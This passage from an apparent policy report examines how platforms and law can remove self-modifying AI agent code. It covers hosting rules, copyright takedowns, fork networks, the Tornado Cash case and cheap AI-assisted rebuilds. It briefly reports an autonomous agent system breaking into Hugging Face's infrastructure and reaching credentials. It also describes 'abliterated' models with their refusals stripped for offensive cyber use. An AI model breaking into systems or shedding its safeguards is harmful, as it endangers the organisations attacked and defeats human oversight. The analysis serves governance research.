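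GitHub makes an exception for very widespread abuse of dual-use code. It may restrict the copy that attackers are using, normally by requiring visitors to log in, and removes it only as a last resort. These restrictions are temporary where possible, and GitHub does not use them to purge every copy. GitHub is stricter on npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, which it regards as a place to install and run code, not for research.

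GitHub's general rules also prohibit content that "is unlawful or promotes unlawful activities" and excessive automated bulk activity. If version A of the sample clause became law, GitHub could remove a loop under the first rule without changing its policy. The second rule could already affect an agent that automatically uploads every version of itself.

GitLab defines malware by intent, as software that someone designs and distributes to cause damage. It makes an exception for research if the project meets three conditions:

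- The description states the purpose and author.
- The readme file contains details that GitLab's security staff can verify, such as a link to a blog post.
- Any malicious files are in password-protected archives, with the password in the documentation.

A university group could meet these conditions in minutes, but an anonymous hobbyist might have trouble with the first two. GitLab also reserves the right to stop uses that violate the "spirit" of its policy, even if no rule forbids them.

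Hugging Face's policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* from ConductAtlas, which tracks platform policies. ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content* reproduces a clause that also lets Hugging Face moderate other content as machine learning advances. Of the three platforms' rules, that clause is the easiest basis for removing a self-modifying agent, because it doesn't require the agent to be malicious.

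There is no mention of self-modifying or autonomous agents in GitHub's rules as of mid-2026, GitLab's acceptable use policy of January 2025 or the Hugging Face categories that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026. GitLab's policy has a long list of AI restrictions, but they apply only to people using GitLab's own AI services.

If GitHub wrote a rule for agents, it would probably follow its *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which extended the malware policy's distinction between actively harmful and dual-use projects to deepfake tools. Under such a rule, GitHub would remove an agent loop offered for breaking into computer systems but continue to host the Darwin Gödel Machine.

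### The Exchange exploit

GitHub's distinction between research and active attacks dates from a dispute in 2021. In early March, Microsoft released emergency fixes for flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers were already using the flaws against tens of thousands of organisations. On 10 March, the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack, on GitHub, which took it down within hours.

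Many researchers accused GitHub of protecting its owner, Microsoft. GitHub replied that its policies did not allow proof-of-concept code for flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. Both sides had a point, since defenders could learn from the code and a fix was available, but many servers still didn't have it.

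GitHub asked for comments on a revised policy in late April and adopted the final version in June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) credits feedback from security researchers and project maintainers for the changes. The new text expressly permitted dual-use security research. It also introduced the login barrier and made removal a last resort, as The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021) describes.

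GitHub might still have removed Jang's post under the revised rule. He had published it as a gist, a small standalone snippet, and GitHub's current rule cites gists as an example of content it can't put behind a login. However, GitHub would have had to find that attackers were using that copy in an ongoing campaign, not just that there was a campaign against the same flaw.

This requirement makes the rule a weak tool against self-modifying agents. If a malicious program downloads a component from GitHub each time it infects a computer, removing the component interrupts the attack. But an installed agent has its own copy of the scaffold and can continue without the repository.

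### Hugging Face after the July intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The break-in gave the company its own reason to reconsider its rules, but its policy on malicious code did not obviously change. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the same prohibitions in November that ConductAtlas had recorded in May.

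Enforcement is harder to explain than the policy text. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration strips out a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3 model remained available to users who accepted certain conditions. So did another developer's version, which the developer described as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested on making ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only the first model.

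In July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Removing safeguards doesn't prove that a model is meant for attacks. The developer of Heretic, a tool that removes them, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A reviewer would have the same problem judging what a self-modifying agent is for, because its ability to write an exploit comes from a general ability to write code.

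According to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, the publication Hive Security attributed the October removal to a breach of the content policy and found no evidence that Nvidia was involved. Some users had suspected Nvidia because it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that the purchase should close in the first half of 2027 and that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who arranged it, resigned in November. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang had promised that the platform would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". Nvidia could keep that promise and still moderate more strictly, for example by accepting models from every developer but banning a type of agent.

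### Copyright notices and youtube-dl

Copyright is the easiest way for outsiders to get code removed from GitHub. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host is protected from damages for its users' infringement if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The user can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

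Only the copyright owner or someone acting for them can send a valid takedown notice, so a regulator or a concerned member of the public can't use this procedure to remove agent code that its own author published. US copyright also requires a human author, so some of the versions that an agent wrote may have no copyright owner. Notices do work against repositories that contain someone else's code, as in the takedowns after the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked.

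The youtube-dl case involved a different part of the same law. youtube-dl is an open-source program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. On 23 October 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, asked GitHub to remove it. The RIAA claimed that the program got around YouTube's technical protection, which would make distributing it illegal under the provisions the studios had used against Corley. The RIAA did not claim to own the code. It also pointed out that the program's automated tests used music videos by Taylor Swift and other well-known artists.

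GitHub removed the youtube-dl repository and the copies the RIAA had listed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation then wrote to GitHub on behalf of the maintainers, arguing that youtube-dl reads the same instructions YouTube sends to every web browser and breaks no encryption. A developer also replaced the tests that used the music videos. GitHub restored the project on 16 November.

GitHub changed its procedure for these claims at the same time. Technical and legal specialists now examine each claim, and the repository stays up if the claim is ambiguous. If they find the claim valid, the owner usually gets a chance to respond or change the code before GitHub removes anything. GitHub also put $1 million into a fund for developers' legal defence.

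This procedure would also make sense for reports about agents. The dispute over youtube-dl became easier to settle once someone had read the code and changed a few tests, and a maintainer could likewise fix an agent that ships with its sandbox switched off. But GitHub adopted the procedure for a specific legal claim, and someone who reports a self-modifying agent usually has no legal claim for GitHub to examine.

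### Making the host liable

Hosts would remove more code if they could be sued for leaving it up, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents most such suits. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the company generally can't recover its losses from GitHub for hosting the agent's code. Another provision of Section 230 protects hosts that remove material in good faith, so the code's author would have trouble suing over a removal.

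Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, so a state that enacted version A could prosecute the hobbyist but probably not GitHub. It does not limit federal criminal law, so Congress could make hosting a loop a crime. If the offence required knowledge, as it probably would, a host would face little legal risk until someone reported a repository. The host would then have a strong reason to remove the repository without looking closely at it.

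The protection is less certain when a platform also runs the code. Hugging Face hosts about a million applications, many of which run on its own servers. A victim could argue that the claim concerns what the company's computers did rather than publishing. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) to allow a claim about an app's own design, but no court has applied it to a hosted agent.

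Section 230 also has an exception for copyright claims, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court made those claims harder to win. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that continuing to serve customers known to infringe is not enough.

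All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor would have kept broader forms of liability.

*Cox* may make it harder to hold a host liable for ignoring a copyright notice. GitHub may still comply with these notices, because Cox carried its customers' traffic whereas GitHub stores the files, and following the DMCA procedure is cheaper than litigating whether that difference matters. The decision also doesn't directly address dangerous software. Still, a lawyer trying to hold GitHub responsible for a self-modifying agent would have to explain why knowing about the agent should be enough for liability when knowing about infringement isn't enough in copyright law. GitHub is also plainly not a service tailored to break-ins.

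### Notices under the Digital Services Act

European law gives the person who reports a repository more influence. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it knows. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report content electronically. A proper notice gives the content's exact location and explains why it is illegal. The sender normally also has to provide a name and email address and confirm that the report is made in good faith. The notice is treated as giving the host knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

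A notice about the Darwin Gödel Machine would fail because it must explain why the content is illegal, and no EU law forbids publishing it. The clause suggested for Article 5 of the AI Act would not change this for a hobbyist. Even for a company's agent, the host would have to assess whether break-ins were foreseeable and the safeguards reasonable, and a careful host could not do that from a notice.

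The law treats a loop differently if someone posts it to help others break into computers. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, if the distributor intends that use. A notice to the platform could quote the publisher's description of the loop as evidence of both purpose and intent.

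The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a host to give reasons to the person whose code it removes. Larger platforms must also offer an internal appeal and cooperate with outside dispute bodies. No one can build an upload filter that reliably detects self-modifying agent code, and an EU law requiring one would also face a legal obstacle, because the DSA forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor everything users upload.

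### Requests from officials

An official who can't order a removal may try asking for one. The main limit on such requests in the United States is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. According to the NRA, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but may not threaten it with punishment to suppress someone else's speech.

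If a Commerce Department official sends GitHub a link to a loop and asks whether it breaks the platform's rules, that is probably persuasion. It becomes coercion if the official adds that Microsoft's export licences may depend on the answer. In cases between these two, courts consider the tone of the request, the official's power over the company and whether the company understood the request as a threat. The official's power could be important for Hugging Face, because the Justice Department has reportedly been making competition inquiries about the Nvidia purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. A polite request from that department would carry more weight than one from an agency with no power over the company.

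A developer whose repository is removed at officials' request may never get a court to rule on whether the request was lawful. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun before much of the contact with officials. A hobbyist would need evidence that a particular request led to a particular removal, and most of that evidence would be in GitHub's email.

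A state can't easily forbid platforms from removing lawful code. Florida and Texas passed laws against some kinds of moderation, which the Supreme Court reviewed in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but its reasoning supported a platform's right to select what it carries. GitHub's claim to that right is weaker than a social network's, since people mostly go there for a repository they already know about. But excluding a whole kind of project looks more like an editorial choice.

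These constitutional limits don't apply to private pressure. In 2025 payment processors pushed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models that imitate real people. The ban worked on Civitai itself, but users had organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment companies have less influence over a hobbyist's repository because it earns nothing.

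### Deciding on a reported repository

A reviewer handling a report about a self-modifying agent would naturally start with the readme file, which gives the publisher's stated purpose for the program. The reviewer can then check whether the code matches that purpose, including whether the agent is tested on programming exercises or on other people's computers, whether the sandbox is on by default, and which network connections it allows. If the report alleges an attack, the reviewer also needs evidence that the attackers used this repository, and should ask whether they still depend on it.

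A report is often poor evidence against a repository. In 2016, both GitHub and GitLab deleted a researcher's list of online shops infected with malware. GitLab first told him that exposing vulnerable systems was "egregious", but then reinstated the list, explaining that the shops' customers were victims too (GitLab, 2016). Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion (Hugging Face, *Moderation*). This lets the maintainer and other developers correct a mistaken report, but it also makes the repository easier to find for anyone looking for a dangerous one.

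Each standard that a platform might apply to these facts produces different mistakes:

| Remove the repository if | Wrongly removed | Wrongly left up |
|---|---|---|
| Its publisher designed or advertised it for attacks | Tools for authorised security testing, if the reviewer relies on the name | The same code with a neutral description |
| Attackers are using this copy now | Research code that attackers happened to choose | A loop for break-ins that nobody has used yet |
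| It can change its own code | The Darwin Gödel Machine and most general coding agents | An improved scaffold published without the loop or file-editing tools |
| It has no sandbox or approval prompt by default | Small prototypes that can't do much harm | Any loop whose user can switch the safeguard off |

The first standard is close to the rules of GitLab and Hugging Face, and the second is close to GitHub's rule on active attacks. GitHub also bans content that promotes unlawful activities, and it can use that ban to cover part of what the second standard misses. The third standard would be the worst choice for a platform whose customers increasingly write software with agents.

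Wrongly removing code is easier to correct than wrongly leaving it up, because an appeal can restore a repository but nobody can recall the downloads. The Fifth Circuit relied on a similar argument when it kept Defense Distributed's gun files offline. The argument is less persuasive for a repository that has been public for months, since forks may survive the removal. For a new repository with a credible report of an attack, GitHub's login barrier is a reasonable first step while someone reads the code. It stops programs from fetching the files anonymously and still lets researchers with an account inspect them, although an attacker can also open an account.

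## Removing copies after code has spread

When GitHub removes a repository, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. GitHub, GitLab and most open-source projects use the version-control system Git. A full Git copy, called a clone, contains the earlier versions of the files as well as the latest ones. Anyone with a recent clone can upload it to another host in minutes and continue development there.

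Git computes an identifier for each saved version of the code from its files and history. If a research paper gives the identifier of the version it used, a reader can download that version from a stranger's mirror and check that nobody has altered it.

### Where the copies are

A researcher who regrets publishing a self-modifying agent on GitHub can't remove other people's forks by deleting the repository or making it private. Each fork belongs to the account of the person who made it. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, if a maintainer deletes a public repository, the oldest active public fork becomes the new parent of the others. If the maintainer makes the repository private instead, the existing forks stay public.

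Copies are also stored outside GitHub, in places where only some have an operator who can be ordered to remove the code.

| Where a copy is | Who could be ordered to remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fork on GitHub | GitHub | Clones and copies on other hosts |
| The Python Package Index, the main registry of Python packages | The Python Software Foundation, a US non-profit that runs it | Installed packages and companies' private mirrors |
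| Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code | Its operators in France | Copies that people have already retrieved |
| IPFS, a peer-to-peer system for storing files | No central operator; the owner of each computer, or a company whose website gives access to the system | Copies on other computers |
| Radicle, a peer-to-peer system for sharing Git repositories | No central operator; the owner of each computer | Copies on other computers |
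| A clone on someone's laptop | That person, if investigators can find them | Everyone else's clones |

IPFS finds a file by a fingerprint of its contents, so any computer that has the file can supply it. But nobody has to keep the file, and an unpopular one becomes unavailable when the last computer storing it goes offline. A hobbyist's agent may therefore last longer in an archive whose operator is subject to court orders than on IPFS, which no court can control.

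### The DeCSS mirrors

The film industry tried to remove copies of DeCSS, the DVD-decryption program from the *Corley* case, one website at a time. Hundreds of sites posted the program in late 1999, and some refused to take it down when they received warning letters. In December, the industry asked a California court for an emergency order, but the court refused. The *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* records that the request listed 72 defendants, 21 by name and the rest only by web address. The industry reserved the right to add more, up to a total of 500.

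People could also use the lawsuits to find copies. Openlaw, a Harvard project, thanked the plaintiffs on its *DeCSS* page for having "generously located many DeCSS sites" and for listing them in their court papers.

Judge Kaplan's August 2000 order against Corley forbade links on Corley's website. Nearly four weeks later, the site had replaced them with a plain-text list of more than 200 addresses that visitors could paste into a browser, according to a Salon article that Linux Today excerpted.

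Researchers who searched the web repeatedly over 26 months, a period that overlapped with the lawsuit, found that the number of pages posting DeCSS and the number linking to it both fell. Seven sites kept their copies throughout. It's hard to know how much the court contributed to the decline, because DeCSS had become obsolete as a way to decrypt DVDs. The researchers thought that people who still posted it did so mainly as a protest.

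### One notice and 8,535 repositories

Removal is much faster when most of the copies are on one platform. Yuzu was an open-source emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on other devices. Nintendo sued its developers in February 2024, and they settled about a week later. On 29 April, Nintendo sent GitHub a notice claiming that Yuzu illegally got around the encryption on its games, the same type of claim the record companies had made about youtube-dl. The notice named about a dozen repositories, and GitHub disabled 8,535 (GitHub, 2024).

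GitHub used to disable every fork automatically when it disabled the parent repository. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that it stopped because forks can differ significantly from the original. The complainant must now normally list each fork. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. The complainant can swear that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most of them infringe to the same extent as the parent. GitHub may then disable the whole network without investigating the forks itself.

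Nintendo used the same exception a year later against Ryujinx, another Switch emulator. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary* (2025) reports that a notice naming nine repositories led to the removal of 4,238. Across all complainants, GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices in 2025. These affected 47,228 repositories, nearly half of which came down in two months. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* attributes this to a few bulk complaints about projects with many forks.

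The emulators came back anyway. Nintendo sent GitHub another notice in February 2026, and its targets still included copies of Yuzu, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wipes out 400 more Switch emulator repositories on GitHub*. MMOHuts' *Nintendo hits more Switch emulators on GitHub with DMCA takedown notices* lists thirteen emulators among the targets. The Escapist (2026) counts two main emulators before the lawsuits and at least twelve after them, including some that developers forked in protest. Nintendo filed seven more notices in August (Android Authority, 2026), which removed 401 repositories. Notebookcheck counts 311 of these as belonging to Suyu, a successor to Yuzu.

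A fork network contains only the copies people make with GitHub's fork function. Someone who downloads the code and uploads it as a new project starts a separate network, which the complainant has to find and report.

A statute on self-modifying agents could similarly require GitHub to remove an entire fork network once a court has ruled against the parent. Mistaken removals would matter more for agents than for emulators. A fork of the Darwin Gödel Machine might add a stricter sandbox, or keep the evolved coding tools and leave out the self-modification loop. GitHub would remove these forks too unless somebody read them first.

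### Tornado Cash

In the Tornado Cash case, the government acted against the software directly. Tornado Cash is a "mixer" for cryptocurrency on Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Users pay into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, which makes it hard to connect the two payments. Some people used it for privacy, including a donor to Ukraine who feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

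On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it. GitHub then took down the main source-code repository and the primary developers' accounts, although the Treasury had not named any of those developers in the listing. EFF complained that the name "Tornado Cash" could mean the source code, the running software, the website or a group of people.

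The Tornado Cash code never completely left GitHub. Other forks had stayed up, according to CryptoPotato's *Researchers Reupload Sanctioned Tornado Cash Code on GitHub*, and later that month Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, openly posted another so that people could study it. EFF represented him and argued that the First Amendment protected both his publication and GitHub's hosting. EFF later said that losing the repository had made it harder for him to use the code in his classes.

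On 13 September, the Treasury made clear that people could interact with the source code as long as they didn't use the mixer. By 22 September, a little over six weeks after the sanctions, GitHub had restored the repositories in read-only form, according to ForkLog. Anyone could read and copy the code again, but the developers couldn't yet resume work on it there.

### Software that nobody can alter

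Removing the repository could not have stopped the mixer, because the mixer ran on Ethereum, not GitHub. It consisted of "smart contracts", programs stored on Ethereum that run when someone sends them a transaction. The developers could originally update the contracts that held the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody, including the developers, has been able to change or delete those contracts.

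Six users sued the Treasury and won in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership normally includes a right to exclude others. Nobody can exclude anyone from the unalterable contracts, so the court concluded that they are not property and that the Treasury had no power to block them. Willett also noted that the contracts had kept working under the sanctions, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

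The Fifth Circuit's ruling is narrow. It did not consider the users' free-speech claim, which they lost in the trial court and didn't appeal. Congress could also amend the sanctions law to cover such software. Willett distinguished these contracts from ones that their developers can still disconnect, and the law firm BCLP doubts that his reasoning applies where an organisation has kept some control over its network.

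Most self-modifying agents would fall on the other side of the line drawn in *Van Loon*, because a maintainer can change or delete the main repository and somebody owns each computer that holds a clone. An agent could be beyond anyone's control in practice because it has too many copies to find, but that is an enforcement problem and gives its publisher no defence under that ruling.

### The odds of removing every copy

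Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent exist and that the authorities have a 99% chance of removing each one. On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 copies survive. If the removals are independent, so that success with one copy doesn't affect the chances for any other, the probability that no copy survives is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

Even for a 50% chance of removing them all, the authorities would need a success rate of about 99.93% for each copy.

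But removals are not independent. GitHub disabled thousands of forks with one decision on Nintendo's notice, and a different decision would have left nearly all of them online. The copies that are hardest to remove also share traits, such as being offline or in a country that ignores the order. The table compares three situations in which the average success rate is 99%.

| Situation | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
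|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 removals are independent | 10 | 0.004% |
| 900 forks stand or fall together, with a 99% chance of removal; the other 100 are independent | 10 | 36% |
| 990 copies are certain to go; 10 are out of reach | 10 | 0% |

Bulk removal makes complete removal far more likely in the middle row. The last row is probably closer to reality for a well-known agent, since one person who refuses to delete a clone is enough to prevent complete removal. All three rows assume that the number of copies stays at 1,000, but an attempt at removal can add copies. Green posted his fork because GitHub had removed the original.

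### What a project loses with its main repository

A restriction can still be useful if some copies survive, provided that far fewer people find and run them. There is no direct measurement of use before and after removal for any of the three cases. The closest evidence is the fall in the number of DeCSS pages. Suyu's fork network was also far smaller than Yuzu's when GitHub disabled it, which may mean that fewer developers followed the successor. But Suyu was a younger project, and people who had seen what happened to Yuzu had good reason to keep their copies elsewhere.

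The effect on developers is easier to trace. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo DMCA Notice Wipes Out 8,535 Yuzu Repos, Mig Switch Also Targeted* argues that an emulator is much harder to revive than a piracy website, because few people have the skills and those who do can't easily go unnoticed. Eden, one of the emulators in the February 2026 notice, lost the repository it used to release new versions. Its users may have to find another source for updates.

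An agent framework removed from GitHub would lose several things that a clone doesn't preserve. GitHub stores bug reports, proposed changes and the discussions around them outside the Git history. It promises to let owners export this material after a removal for circumvention, as far as the law allows. Tutorials and installation scripts would point to a dead address. GitHub ranks repositories partly by their stars and watchers, the counts of people who have bookmarked or follow a project, and a new copy starts with none. Contributors would have to agree on which fork to continue, or divide their work among several.

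How useful an old copy remains depends on the project. The Darwin Gödel Machine's repository accompanies a finished paper, and a researcher can work from an old clone almost as well as from the original. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that writes its own skills, has ordinary users who need updates. An old copy that relies on a commercial model will stop working if the provider retires the model or changes how programs connect to it, and will stay broken until someone fixes it. Users who run a downloaded model don't have this problem.

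Casual users are probably the easiest to deter, since many will give up if the first search result is a dead link. Nintendo has also asked Google to stop listing pages on about 75 domains that advertised another Switch device. Deterring casual users would do little to stop criminals, who have a reason to keep looking, but it would do more to prevent accidents, because casual users are less likely to set up a sandbox properly.

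Removal can also make the remaining copies more dangerous. If OpenClaw's maintainers found a flaw that let strangers take control of an agent, they would normally publish a fix in the main repository. After a removal, many users would never receive that fix, and their agents would keep running with the flaw.

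## Rebuilding removed agent code with AI coding assistants

Even if the authorities deleted every copy of an agent, a person who knew how it worked could ask an AI coding assistant to write another. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper explains how the system's loop chooses a parent, edits it and tests the result, and the paper would still be available if the code were banned. Whether removal achieves anything depends mostly on how much of an agent's performance comes from code that an assistant can write from a description.

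### How small a working scaffold can be

The original BabyAGI has 140 lines, of which 105 are code and the rest comments and blank lines, according to its readme file by Nakajima, the venture capitalist who wrote the script. In Arize's *What Is BabyAGI?*, he recalls that his earlier version could search the web and write to files, but that he removed those tools before the release. The published script was mainly a demonstration. According to VIPS's teaching page *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, it showed thousands of developers the pattern but didn't solve real problems well.

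Much better agents are now about as short. mini-SWE-agent, from the team that built the SWE-bench benchmark, has a core of about 100 lines of Python. According to the project's readme (mini-swe-agent), everything else, including the connection to the model, takes roughly 100 more. In July 2025 it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with a scaffold it never published. With Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model, mini-SWE-agent reached 74%.

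The first result surprised the developers. Their explanation, in a post by the SWE-agent team, is that older models were good at little besides chatting, so they needed complicated scaffolds to do useful work. By 2025, companies were training models specifically to work as coding agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold scored 59.5% on 200 SWE-bench tasks with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and task sets differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the shorter scaffold is better. But in mid-2025, someone who just wanted a capable coding agent could do about as well with a 100-line scaffold and a newer model as with an older model and a scaffold that took two weeks to evolve.

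Neither BabyAGI nor mini-SWE-agent has a self-improvement loop, but adding one is ordinary programming.

### The Claude Code leak

In spring 2026, an accident showed how quickly people can rebuild a scaffold after its owner tries to remove it. Anthropic had kept the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, secret. At the end of March, it released version 2.1.88 through the package registry npm and accidentally included a debugging file of about 60 megabytes. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. The security researcher Chaofan Shou quickly noticed the leak. Anthropic blamed human error and said that no customer data had leaked.

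The model's weights didn't leak either, only the scaffold. It contained dozens of finished features Anthropic hadn't released. One would let Claude review its latest session for possible improvements and carry the lessons into later conversations. That resembles the mildest kind of self-modification, which changes only stored notes.

Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository and 96 named forks. It also used the exception for large fork networks that Nintendo had relied on, so GitHub disabled the whole network, which PiunikaWeb (2026) counted at over 8,100 repositories. Some reports, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, wrongly describe this as 8,100 separate takedown requests.

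Many developers complained that they had lost repositories containing no leaked code. Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the 96 forks it had listed, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called the wider removals "not intentional", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. The narrower takedown probably missed many copies. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had forked the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it, although some of those forks may not have contained the leak.

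By the next morning, a developer had rewritten Claude Code in Python as a program called Claw Code. According to a readme for Claw Code, the developer directed the work through a tool built on OpenAI's Codex, a coding assistant, in a session that went from "reading the original harness structure" to a working program with tests. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, describes the takedowns as aimed at direct copies in TypeScript, the language of the original.

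Claw Code stayed online and kept growing. A later version is 96% written in another programming language, Rust. According to its page, no repository has ever passed 100,000 stars faster, and the project doesn't claim to own the original Claude Code material.

The case is good evidence that removing copies of a program's source code doesn't remove another program that does a similar job. It is weaker evidence that a program can be rebuilt from a description, because the developer could read the entire original code. The fact that Claw Code passes its own tests also doesn't show that it works as well as Claude Code.

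### Clean rooms, real and satirical

Claw Code's developer calls it a "clean-room" rewrite. The term comes from the 1980s, when Compaq wanted to sell computers that could run IBM's software but had no right to copy the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine. As the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk recount, Compaq used two isolated teams. One wrote a specification of what IBM's program did, and the other wrote new code from it without seeing IBM's code. An AI coding session that begins by reading the original code doesn't meet that standard.

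MALUS, a website that spread widely among programmers in March 2026, offers "Clean Room as a Service". It claims that its robots can recreate any open-source project so that a company can use the result without following the original licence. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, calls it "brutal satire" but admits he needed a moment to be sure it was a joke. Futurism's *Clean Room as a Service* treats it as a working process. An additional problem with an AI clean room is that the model writing the new code may have seen the old code in its training data.

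Even a perfect clean room wouldn't make it lawful to rebuild a banned agent. Compaq used one to show that it hadn't copied IBM's text, and a MALUS customer would use one to try to escape a licence on software that anyone may download. But a law against publishing software that rewrites itself would also cover code written independently.

### What a rebuild costs

Suppose that a scaffold and its self-improvement loop come to 5,000 lines, about 25 times the length of mini-SWE-agent. If each line takes ten tokens and the model costs $20 per million output tokens, writing it once costs

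5,000 × 10 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $1.

This estimate covers little more than the cost of generating the code. An assistant also has to read its instructions and the existing files, which the provider bills as input. Someone has to run tests, the assistant has to fix what fails, and some attempts are discarded. The estimate also excludes the cost of the supervisor's time.

A much larger project gives an idea of the difference. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the language Zig into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, and two of them reviewed each change that another had written.

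Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000 at standard prices, for 690 million output tokens and many more input tokens. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 680 output tokens and 16 cents per line. The table applies both rates to agents of different sizes.

| Program | Lines | Ten output tokens a line | Bun's cost per line |
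|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, including its supporting code | 200 | $0.04 | $33 |
| Scaffold with a self-improvement loop | 5,000 | $1 | $820 |
| Claude Code, as leaked | 512,000 | $102 | $84,000 |

Rebuilding a 5,000-line agent would probably cost between the two figures. Bun is harder to rebuild than a typical agent, since a memory-handling mistake can crash it, and its first complete Rust version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. But Sumner had all of the original code and a test suite with more than a million checks to show whether the new version behaved like the old one, which someone rebuilding a banned program might lack. Even with them, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, but many hobbyists could afford $820 even if he had understated the cost by half.

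### A ban on text and a ban on function

A platform can find exact copies of a banned repository by comparing files, but this method misses a rewritten version because its files don't match the originals. A Python program rewritten in TypeScript, for example, has hardly any lines in common with the original.

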